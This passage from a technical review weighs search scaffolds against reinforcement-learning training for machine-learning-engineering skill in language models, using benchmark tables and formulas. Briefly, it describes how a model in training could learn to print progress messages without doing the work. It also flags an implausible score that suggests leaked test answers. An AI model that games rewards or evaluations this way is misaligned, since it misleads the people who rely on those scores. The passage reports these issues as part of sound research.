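and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, other things being equal. The last two terms add up to least when c equals m, so the rule avoids machines where a job would exhaust one resource and leave the other stranded. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen, then measured the saving across all its data centres.

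These gains matter to a company that trains AI models, but they come from making computation more efficient. The work most like machine learning engineering is in one of the white paper's mathematical results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The search began with a standard program that finds such methods by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. In the example that Novikov and colleagues print, the models changed the optimiser, shrank the starting values, added noise to the gradients, wrote new loss terms and widened the range of settings to try, over 15 successive mutations. Fixed models can therefore propose the kinds of change an engineer makes to improve a neural network when a scaffold prompts them repeatedly, though the result can't show whether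 they learned these techniques from text or from practice.

### What the loop and the model each contribute

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two mathematical problems, the search for faster matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the version without evolution, every prompt contained the original program, so the scaffold only sampled from the models repeatedly. Another version left out the background information. On matrix multiplication, the team also tried using only a small model, evolving only the loss function, and stopping the models from improving their own prompts.

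Every removal made the results worse, averaged over three runs, though the paper plots the losses without stating their size. The version without evolution best supports the first view, because it shows that building on good programs beats drawing many independent samples. The version with only a small model is evidence against that view, because the same loop achieved less with a weaker model. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve kept improving with stronger models. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, but a strong model seems able to replace many trials. An exclusion rule raises the reverse question of how many trials it takes to replace a missing skill.

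### Customers' reports in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the scaffold as a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) says that customers must provide only a starting program and an evaluator.

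Several customers used AlphaEvolve for ordinary machine learning engineering. The retailer Coolblue applied it to a 28-day demand forecast. After 200 iterations, the forecast error fell by more than 5% because of new input features, a combination of several regression models and better preparation of the target values. Kaggle competitors use the same methods to win medals. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. The advertising group WPP says that manual work had improved its models' accuracy by only about 1%, and that AlphaEvolve added 5–10%.

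These are customers' own reports in Google's marketing, and none compares AlphaEvolve with engineers who had the same three weeks, or with the same model in a plain agent loop. The customers also contributed their own skill. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. This is often easier in machine learning, because the error on held-out data provides a score from the start.

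### Open versions and autoresearch

People outside Google can run this kind of search with open-source software. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes another that aims to use fewer samples. It balances promising parent programs against unexplored ones, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several models to use. One common test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.634, AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. *CodeEvolve* (2025) uses open-weight models and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

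In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released an even simpler search called autoresearch (Karpathy, 2026). It gives a coding agent a small but real setup for training a language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved, and repeats this all night. The person writes only a text file of instructions. Autoresearch is almost exactly the overnight program in the exclusion-rule example.

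According to Data Science Dojo, Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days on nanochat, training code he had already tuned. It found about 20 real improvements, which together reduced the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2. VibeCodeHQ, a website about programming with AI, reports 15 successes in 83 experiments on one GPU and 29 in 276 on a larger machine. The success rate was 18% in the run of 83 experiments, 11% in the run of 276 and 3% in the run of 700, but the setups differed, so this may not be a trend. Some of the changes kept in the two shorter runs may also have scored well by luck.

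*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain et al., 2026) compared the autoresearch prompt with more elaborate searches on 22 machine learning tasks, ten of them from MLE-bench. Every method used the same model to write code and had eight hours per run. By average score, autoresearch beat a tree search on ten tasks, lost on eleven and tied on one. Against MLEvolve, an evolutionary search, it won on seven, lost on thirteen and tied on two. Many of these differences were small. So with a good enough model, a one-page prompt gives much of the benefit of a search scaffold.

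### The same search with and without weight updates

Four projects let the model learn from its own attempts during the search. This learning might count as training under an exclusion rule, but comparing the model with a fixed version of itself shows how much search achieves alone.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, built on OpenEvolve and used two small open models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights. In each step the model writes 16 revisions of each of 32 parent programs, 512 in all. In one version of the experiment, these programs only go into the database. In the other, group relative policy optimization also adjusts the model's weights to favour the better revisions. If I is the score of the starting program, F the average final score with fixed weights and U the average with updates, then search alone achieves a share of the gain equal to

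(F − I) / (U − I).

The published averages over three runs give these shares:

| Problem | Model | Same number of steps | Extra steps for the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles | 1.5 billion | 77% | 82% |
| Packing circles | 8 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | 1.5 billion | 97% | 98% |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | 8 billion | 98% | 98% |
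| Hadamard matrix | 1.5 billion | 54% | 103% |
| Hadamard matrix | 8 billion | 95% | 96% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 8 billion | 92% | 93% |

In the last column, the fixed version had three times as many steps with the small model and about one and a half times as many with the larger one. Wang and colleagues say that updating the weights consistently gives better results. That holds for the best run on each problem, but on the Hadamard matrix the small model's average was higher without updates once it had the extra steps. The percentages also make the fixed version look better than it was, because the starting programs were poor and the first improvements were easy. On the second autocorrelation inequality, for instance, the best human result was 0.9414. With the same number of steps, the fixed model averaged 0.9411 and the updated one 0.9444.

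The choice of model mattered more than the updates. On the circle problem, OpenEvolve with the small model averaged 1.10 after 512 programs and 2.13 after 600 times as many (307,200). That was still far below the larger model, which passed 2.63 with about 33,000 programs and no updates.

Wang and colleagues also tried training without search, starting every attempt from the original program. This did worse than search with fixed weights. They explain that a model has almost no chance of writing a record-breaking program in a single attempt, so it rarely has a success to learn from.

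Another of their experiments supports the view that the skill has to be trained. They took the small model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze its weights and ran the search again. It improved faster than the original model on circle packing and also did better on average on problems it had never trained on. Rewarding the model only for correctly formatted edits gave no such benefit, so it had learned something about improving programs in general. But an exclusion rule would permit practice on circle packing, and a developer might supply the same skill that way.

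Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train more aggressively. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 25,600 attempts at a single problem in 50 rounds and updates the weights after each round, for about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best attempt counts. The method therefore gives an attempt with reward R the weight

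e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting program).

With β = 10, rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 get weights of about 0.05, 0.14 and 2.81, so nearly all the learning comes from the best attempt. Using the open model gpt-oss-120b, the method produced a GPU kernel that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It also scored 0.380876 on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve had scored 0.380924 and people 0.380927.

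The comparison with AlphaEvolve changes both the model and the method. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran matched controls, giving the fixed model 25,600 independent attempts and OpenEvolve the same number. They warn that OpenEvolve's long prompts took up so much of the context window that many of its answers were cut off. The OpenEvolve control therefore probably understates what search with fixed weights can achieve.

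*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that performance on code tasks with finely graded rewards peaked after one or two updates and then fell. The paper attributes the contrast with TTT-Discover to the graded rewards, which leave less to explore. Its model also had only 320 attempts to learn from, one-eightieth as many as TTT-Discover's.

The evidence closest to machine learning engineering comes from Juneja and colleagues. They divide the work between a "scientist" model, which chooses an earlier experiment to build on and proposes the next one, and an "executor", which writes and runs the code. The scientist was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with or without weight updates during the search. Gemini 3 Flash was the executor in both cases. These are six of the twelve tasks, with OpenAI's larger model o3 for comparison:

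| Task | Supplied baseline | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, updated | o3, fixed | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (loss, lower is better) | 4.67 | 4.34 | 3.52 | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 33.8 | 56.7 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 99.0 |
| Playing Breakout | 48.8 | 48.8 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding a way through mazes | 15.7 | 30.4 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.5 |
| Classifying small images (accuracy) | 0.497 | 0.957 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
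| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy, %) | 52.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 92.5 |

On a scale where the supplied baseline is 0 and the best human result is 1, updating the small model's weights during the search raised its average from 0.72 to 1.01. One task distorts both figures. The updated model's program predicted Titanic survivors with 99.8% accuracy, against 83% for the best human, which suggests that the answers had leaked. Without that task, the averages are 0.52 and 0.77, so the fixed model scored about two-thirds as high as the updated one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first four tasks in the table. By the same calculation, o3, a stronger model, averages 0.85 with fixed weights, slightly above the updated small model.

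### Models that already had the skill

No developer trained any of these models under an exclusion rule. If Gemini 2.0 learned to change optimisers and loss functions from papers and published code, a model trained under the rule would know the same techniques, and much of AlphaEvolve's gain should carry over to it. If Gemini 2.0 learned them by running experiments in training, a model trained under the rule would start the same loop with worse proposals.

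Juneja and colleagues' experiment has a similar gap. An exclusion rule would remove practice at both choosing experiments and writing code, but this experiment weakened only the first. The small scientist model may have had little practice at choosing experiments, and a separate executor wrote the code. With o3 as the scientist, the normalised score on language modelling ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 depending on the executor.

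Another obstacle is the number of trials the search needs. A computer can check a packing of circles quickly and exactly, while a training run is slower and gives a noisier result. Even if each run took only five minutes, as in autoresearch, the 33,000 programs that the larger ThetaEvolve model tried would occupy one GPU for almost four months. A 24-hour attempt at an MLE-bench competition has time for 288 such runs, and many of the competitions need longer ones. With so few trials, the search depends much more on the model proposing good experiments early, a skill that practice in training might teach.

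## The view that the skill has to be trained

An overnight search with time for 50 experiments can succeed only if the underlying model proposes a winning idea within 50 tries. Suppose each proposal wins with probability p, independently of the others. All N proposals fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the search succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 50 and p = 0.02, this is about 64%. With p = 0.0001, it is about 0.5%, and the search would need roughly 10,000 experiments to reach 64%. Even at five minutes each, these would take one GPU five weeks. If practice in training raises p from 0.0001 to 0.02, it helps the user as much as running 200 times as many experiments.

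One objection is that each result in a search changes the next proposal, so the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the winning program needs two changes, and the model proposes each of them once in 100 tries. A single proposal contains both with probability 0.0001. But if the first change alone improves the score, the scaffold keeps it and the model only has to find the second. The chance of success then rises from 0.5% to about 9% with 50 experiments, and from 2% to about 60% with 200. This may be why AlphaEvolve did better when it built on good programs than when it sampled repeatedly from the original one.

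The reply holds only if each useful step improves the score by itself, and some don't. A larger network may score worse until the engineer also lowers the learning rate, and a greedy search will have discarded it by then. The model must also be able to use the feedback, and small models often can't. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) noticed this when they gave a small model its own failed programs to debug. People who think the skill has to be trained expect reinforcement learning to help with both problems, by making good proposals more likely and by teaching the model to interpret results.

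### One training run per competition

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. In each attempt, the model wrote a complete program, and the reward was the program's score from the benchmark's grader. Ordinary reinforcement learning had two problems.

One trouble was that experiments take very different lengths of time. When many programs run in parallel and the training program updates the weights as results arrive, quick programs report back more often. Suppose the model writes programs of type x with probability π(x), and each takes time Δt to run. A training period of length T then yields about

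π(x) · T / Δt

results from that type. A one-minute program produces 60 times as many updates as a one-hour program that the model writes equally often, and slow programs may also hit the time limit. On the competition about requests for free pizza, the model soon settled on logistic regressions that ran in under a second and scored 0.64.

Yang and colleagues corrected the bias by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels the Δt in the formula. The weights then move in the direction of the average of

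Δt · A · ∇ log π(x),

where A measures how much better than expected the program scored and ∇ log π(x) is the direction that makes the program more likely. In practice, they divided Δt by its average over the batch to avoid very large updates. The model then explored slower methods such as gradient boosting, and its best pizza program scored 0.663 on average. Its programs still tended to get faster as training went on.

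The other problem was that the grader gives no credit for near misses. A program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong folder scores no higher than one that can't load the data. To provide partial credit, Yang and colleagues had an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-3B add lines to each program that print progress messages, such as "loaded data" and "trained model". A complete failure scored −10, and each expected message that appeared in the output added 0.1. A program that imported its packages, loaded the data and defined a model before crashing would get −9.7. A valid submission received its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. A separate copy of the model had to add the lines because the model in training would otherwise have learned to print the messages without doing the work.

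After training, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE by an average of 22% over 12 competitions. These are six of them:

| Competition | Better score | Qwen2.5-3B in AIDE, untrained | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE | Qwen2.5-3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who gets a free pizza | higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Extracting phrases from tweets | higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
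| Matching phrases in patents | higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| Diagnosing plant diseases | higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Classifying leaves | lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Identifying authors of horror stories | lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.404 |

The paper also compares the trained model with Llama 3.1 405B and with GPT-4o running for 100 hours, both in AIDE. It says the trained model scored best on 8 of the 12 competitions, but its table shows only 7, because Llama did better on one competition with tabular data. The comparison with the same small model before training is more relevant to an exclusion rule, and the trained version beat the untrained one in AIDE on all 12 competitions.

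However, several choices in the experiment favoured training. Yang and colleagues kept only competitions where the untrained model could write at least one valid solution in 128 tries. Each competition had its own training run, which lasted one to three days on eight GPUs. The reward came from the grader, so the model learned from scores on the hidden test answers, which AIDE never saw. The reported result is the best of 128 final programs according to that grader, whereas AIDE had to choose its submission by validation score.

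The method is therefore closer to TTT-Discover, which updates a model's weights while searching on one problem, than to the general practice that an exclusion rule would withhold. Yang and colleagues leave training one agent on many tasks and testing it on new ones to future work. The systems they compared against were also weak by current standards.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, which is why training has to start with competitions the model can sometimes solve. If a winning idea has probability 0.0001, a batch of 128 attempts contains it only about 1.3% of the time, so training on that problem alone has little advantage over search. Training on many problems could do better, because a habit learned on problems where success is common may raise the probability of success on problems where it is rare.

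### Practice on some competitions, tests on others

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, tested for such transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on nine machine learning tasks and tested it on three of these and on ten new ones from MLE-bench. The training began with imitation. GPT-4o-mini produced 10,000 example runs of up to 15 steps, following a varied stock of ideas, and Qwen learned to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning then started from points inside these runs and rewarded only the next step, since waiting for whole runs would have taken too long. A step that crashed earned −1, and a step that merely inspected a file earned 0. A successful edit earned

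(score after the edit − score before it) / (best human score − starting score).

Liu and colleagues measured the average improvement over a supplied starter program across 13 tasks. The trained model achieved 16.4%. Its untrained version was too weak for search to help much, and achieved only 0.8% in AIDE and 1.4% in MLAB. GPT-5 achieved 21.0% in AIDE.

On the ten new tasks, the gain grew with the number of tasks used in reinforcement learning. It was close to zero after imitation alone, about 3% after reinforcement learning on three tasks, 6% after six and 16% after nine. This is good evidence that practice transfers to new tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain because two of the ten tasks supply nearly four-fifths of the final gain. Without those two, the average gain is about 4%. The gain on new tasks also depended on the imitation stage. When Liu and colleagues skipped it and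 started reinforcement learning from the standard instruction-following version of Qwen, performance improved by 13% on the practised tasks but fell by 12% on the new ones.

In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, and no teacher. They trained it on 134 Kaggle competitions after removing 68 that overlapped with MLE-bench. The model again practised single steps, using the same three operators as AIDE. The result of each program it ran became a new starting point for training, so the model practised debugging its own programs when they crashed and improving them when they worked.

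Cai and colleagues also had to choose which starting points were worth the cost of running experiments. Under group relative policy optimization, the model learns nothing from a starting point where all its attempts get the same reward. The training program therefore favours starting points with a high value of

σ · (1 − μ),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the latest rewards there. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give about 0.11. Four rewards of 0.9 give zero, and so do four failures. Exercises of middling difficulty thus get most of the computation.

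The reward for a valid program combined its quality with its progress. Let s be the share of human entrants it beat and s₀ the share that the previous program beat, or zero for a draft or a repair. The reward was approximately

0.7s + 0.3 · max(0, (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)).

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 earns 0.49 for quality and 0.075 for progress. The progress term is smaller, but it seems to have been essential. In a shorter training run without it, the medal rate fell to 19.7%, below that of the untrained model.

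Cai and colleagues then gave each version of the model 12 hours per competition on the 22 Lite tasks:

| | Untrained Qwen3-30B | Trained Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to a first valid submission | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Medal rate of the first valid submission | 10.7% | 27.3% |
| Runs with a valid submission | 84.8% | 100% |
| Medal rate after 12 hours | 27.3% | 51.5% |

With three runs per competition, the final rates equal 18 and 34 medals in 66 attempts. The trained model's medal rate was close to that of GPT-5.2, a frontier model of late 2025 (56.1%), and higher than that of a Qwen model without this training that has almost eight times as many weights (37.9%).

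Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. After 12 hours of search, the untrained model reached the medal rate that the trained model had with its first valid submission, so search made up for about as much as training had added at the start. But the trained model also improved with search, gaining 24 points over the 12 hours while the untrained one gained 17. The untrained model had largely stopped improving within six hours, while the trained one was still improving at the end. More time would probably not have closed the gap, though nobody ran the untrained model for several days to check.

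How much skill a rule withholds also depends on how well the developer would have trained the model. Much of the trained model's advantage came from well-chosen exercises. Ordinary group relative policy optimization with the same number of steps raised the medal rate only to 34.9%, and imitating 14,000 successful steps from the main training run raised it to 36.4%. The untrained model's three runs had a standard deviation of about six points, so gains this small could be partly noise.

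The main training run took two days, with 16 H200 GPUs to train the model and 80 cheaper ones to run its experiments. A well-funded university group could afford that, so if a developer left this training out of an open-weight model, others might simply add it later.

Developers are also making it easier to produce practice tasks in bulk. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents select past Kaggle competitions, turn them into tasks with hidden tests, and check and repair those tasks. People then review the tasks and exclude any with unresolved problems in the labels or scoring. A model trains on the remaining tasks by imitation and further post-training.

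### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Training may raise scores by teaching the model to write programs that it would practically never have written before, or only by making it write more often the good programs that it previously wrote occasionally. Search should recover more of the skill in the second case, because an evaluator can pick out an untrained model's rare successes. If the programs are new, a search with fixed weights may never find them with a practical amount of compute.

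Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

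An invented example shows how training can have both effects. Suppose an untrained model solves every problem in a test with probability 0.05. Training raises this to 0.6 for half the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt per problem, the untrained model solves 5% of the problems and the trained model solves 30%. With 100 attempts, the untrained model solves over 99% and the trained model solves 50%. Yue and colleagues followed a real training run in which the success rate with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts fell.

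Two further checks suggested that the trained models had learned nothing fundamentally new. The problems they solved were nearly a subset of those the untrained models could solve. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the untrained model, and found that they resembled the answers the untrained model was already most likely to give. Lucky guesses don't explain the untrained models' success. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level maths problems that one untrained model solved, at least one of its attempts reached the answer by correct reasoning.

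Yue and colleagues then compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. With each one, the untrained model scored more than 40 points higher with 256 attempts than the trained model did with one. A search that could always pick out a correct answer would therefore score far higher with the untrained model than the trained model does in a single attempt.

Unlike reinforcement learning, training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, let a model solve more problems than before at every number of attempts. ML-Agent's training combined both methods, so some of its ability may have come from imitating GPT-4o-mini. A rule that excludes only reinforcement learning would permit such imitation.

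A search that relies on repeated attempts usually needs an evaluator to recognise the good ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without one. If an untrained model writes answer x with probability p(x), they aim to draw answers in proportion to

p(x)^α.

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Nobody can calculate this for all possible answers, so the program approximates it by repeated rewriting:

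1. The model writes the next block of the answer.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old text x with the new text x′. If q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x, it accepts the rewrite with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)]).
4. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

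Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose likely next words more consistently, is a simpler way to favour likely answers, but it can commit the model to an opening with many mediocre continuations. Karan and Du give an example with two-letter answers, in which "ab" has probability 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each (the example omits the remaining 0.10). With α = 2, their method gives the opening "a" a weight of 0.40², or 0.16, and "b" a weight of 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. A lower temperature instead gives "b" a weight of (0.25 + 0.25)², or 0.25, which makes "b" the more likely opening even though the most likely answer starts with "a".

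Karan and Du compared these methods with models that had practised on maths problems by reinforcement learning:

| Model and test | Untrained | Lower temperature | Repeated rewriting | Reinforcement learning on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
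| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On the maths test, repeated rewriting recovered 86–87% of the gain from training but generated almost nine times as much text. Lowering the temperature alone recovered more than half of the gain, which suggests that much of what training added was consistency. The programming results look even better for sampling, but the training covered only maths, so they don't show how sampling compares with training on programming.

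This evidence strongly supports the view that search can replace training, but it comes from short problems that a model can answer in one go. In machine learning engineering, the most probable program is often familiar and mediocre, like the logistic regressions that Nam and colleagues observed, so favouring probable answers would produce more such programs. The search would need an evaluator to reward less obvious ideas, and each evaluation would require running an experiment.

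The dispute continued into 2026. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends the sampling approach by using the model's own uncertainty as a guide. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities it had before that training. Yue and colleagues had suggested that current methods might explore too little, and that training agents over many rounds of interaction could overcome the limit. Machine learning engineering involves such interaction, although ML-Agent and AceGRPO trained on one step at a time.

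Even if training adds only reliability, that can matter a great deal when experiments are slow. Suppose an untrained model catches up with a trained one after 200 attempts. On a maths problem, the extra attempts may cost a few dollars. If each attempt means training a neural network for an hour, the 200 attempts take more than eight days on one GPU. A user with 200 GPUs could finish them in an hour, but would still pay for every run.

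## The view that general coding training already supplies the skill

A programmer who has never trained a neural network already knows how to debug and knows to test a change on a small example before starting a long job. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks may give a language model the same habits, in which case an exclusion rule would withhold little.

Agent training sometimes carries over to other tasks. *Tmax* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 13,565 generated command-line tasks. The trained models also got better at fixing bugs in real software and at AIME, a school mathematics competition, but neither is machine learning engineering. Qwen3-30B could already write code before Cai and colleagues trained it on Kaggle competitions, and it still improved a great deal, though a much stronger model may have less to learn.

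Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested strong models in a series of increasingly elaborate scaffolds. Each comparison kept the model, time limit and hardware (one A100 GPU) the same. The team used 30 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks, only five of them from the easy Lite subset, and left one of the 30 out of its early experiments. Unless stated otherwise, the model was GLM 5.2, which has open weights. Besides the medal rate, the team reports a percentile, the percentage of human leaderboard entries that the agent beats.

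### From a chat interface to a coding agent

In the study's simplest scaffold, the model receives the task and a summary of the data through a chat interface and replies with a complete program. The scaffold runs the program and sends back the error log if it fails, much as AIDE drafts and debugs. The team compared this with a coding agent, a model that can read and write files and run commands within one continuing session. The agent can look at the data and try code on small samples before starting one full training run. Both had six hours.

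GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another large open-weight model, did far better as coding agents. This was the largest effect of any change in the study. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, also improved.

The DeepSeek V4 results are the most direct evidence about training. The preview versions did about equally well with either interface, while the final versions did clearly better as coding agents. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, the final versions have comparable base models but much more training as coding agents. They suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that this training teaches a model to do what scaffolds used to do for it, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding what to try next. The evidence is less certain for Flash, the smaller DeepSeek model, because the team may have swapped its preview and final labels. The paper's list of model files gives a dated file as the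 Flash preview and an undated one as the final version, the reverse of its entries for the larger Pro model.

### Four search policies and one long session

The team next linked coding agent sessions into a 24-hour search. Each session produces one program and a written account of its design, and the search policy chooses which earlier program and account a later session builds on. Earlier work on AIRA, a family of search scaffolds, had found gains from designing the search policy and the operators together.

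Three of the policies are simple. One always continues from the latest program, another from the program with the best validation score, and a third starts afresh every time. The fourth, UCB1, balances promising programs against neglected ones. It gives each program the value

r / (V − 1) + 0.75 · √(ln(V + 1) / (C + 1)),

where V is the number of programs in the tree and C is the number of direct revisions the program already has. The rank r compares the best score among the program and its descendants with the other scores, counting up from 0 for the worst. Suppose a tree holds five programs, of which the best has three revisions and the second best has none. The best gets 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 and the second best gets 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, so the search works on the second best next.

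The table below gives average percentiles after 24 hours. Malena, in the last row, is a single long session with no outer search. The selection gap is the difference between the best submission an agent produced and the one it chose by its own validation score.

| Method | Submission chosen | Best submission produced | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start every time | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
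| Continue from the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Continue from the best program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

The four policies hardly differ. The largest gap is UCB1's 2.71-point lead over fresh starts, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 6.60. Sessions often finished early, but each could take up to six hours, so a 24-hour search may contain only a handful of programs. With so few programs to choose from, a search policy can't make much difference. The result is therefore weak evidence about a search like AIDE's, which can build a tree of 500 programs.

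In Malena, the model chooses what to try for the whole 24 hours. It registers each submission with a validation score and has tools for checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. Whenever the model stops early, the scaffold reports how much time is left and prompts it to continue. This addresses early stopping, which lost GPT-4o many medals in the plain agent loops of 2024.

Malena's medal rate was 59.4%, which was 6.6 points higher than both UCB1 and the greedy policy and 11.9 points higher than fresh starts. The intervals for these differences exclude zero, though barely for UCB1 (0.4 to 12.9).

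Much of the advantage seems to come from choosing the right submission. By percentile, the best programs from fresh starts were as good as Malena's, but the scaffold often submitted a different one. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the validation scores weren't comparable. Each fresh session sets aside its own validation data, so a program with an accuracy of 0.91 in one session may be worse than one with 0.90 in another, while a single long session can use the same data throughout. In a 12-hour experiment, they gave every fresh session the same validation set-up, and the selection gap fell from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the programs also got worse, and the final submissions were no better.

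### Adding tools, advice and more agents

The team then tried to improve Malena. Removing both the time-and-hardware tool and the background jobs cut the medal rate to 50.6%, but removing only the background jobs did no harm (62.1%). GLM 5.2 therefore seems to need help keeping track of time. Adding automatic messages at set points in the run lowered the medal rate to 48.9%, perhaps by distracting the model.

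One of these experiments comes close to testing whether a scaffold can supply an engineer's habits through written guidance. The team gave the agent eight short guides to machine learning engineering, on topics such as building a strong baseline quickly, isolating the effect of one component, and changing approach when progress stops. On 14 of the harder tasks, with 12 hours for each, the medal rate was 38.1% with the guides and 40.3% without them. GLM 5.2 may already have known their contents. It may also have left some guides unread, since the agent saw only one-line descriptions until it chose to open a guide.

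More agents didn't help either. These are medal rates on the same 14 tasks with 24 hours each:

| Version of Malena | Submission chosen | Best submission produced |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate work | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that can send each other messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Only the last version is significantly worse than the single agent. The three agents had to share one GPU, so they might do better with one GPU each. The team leaves better ways of coordinating agents to future work.

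A 24-hour session can also overflow a model's context window. To test the effect, the team made GLM 5.2 summarise its history at 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of using its full million-token window. It summarised 9.5 times per run on average, discarding about 76% of the accumulated text each time. The medal rate on ten tasks fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, with widely overlapping intervals. A longer context probably helps, but the model could still win medals after losing most of its history several times.

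### Malena against four published scaffolds

The team then repaired four faulty MLE-bench tasks, removing leaked answers from three and restoring missing data in the fourth, and compared Malena with four open-source scaffolds. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs through separate calls to the model, which can't run code itself. In the other three, the model uses tools. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and tests each one in a separate copy of the code. AiScientist has no search tree, but it keeps logs of its work and can call subagents. ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers, in parallel if the user chooses.

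The table gives the medal rate for the chosen submission, followed in brackets by the rate for the best submission produced:

| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% (65.6%) | 62.5% (65.0%) | 44.4% (48.9%) | 17.8% (22.2%) |
| Arbor | 60.0% (61.1%) | 45.8% (47.5%) | 50.0% (51.1%) | not reported |
| AiScientist | 52.2% (53.3%) | 47.1% (49.9%) | 45.6% (45.6%) | 20.0% (23.3%) |
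| MLEvolve | 50.0% (63.3%) | 39.2% (50.0%) | 26.7% (40.0%) | 22.2% (31.1%) |
| ScienceFlow | not reported | 24.4% (40.0%) | 34.4% (40.0%) | not reported |

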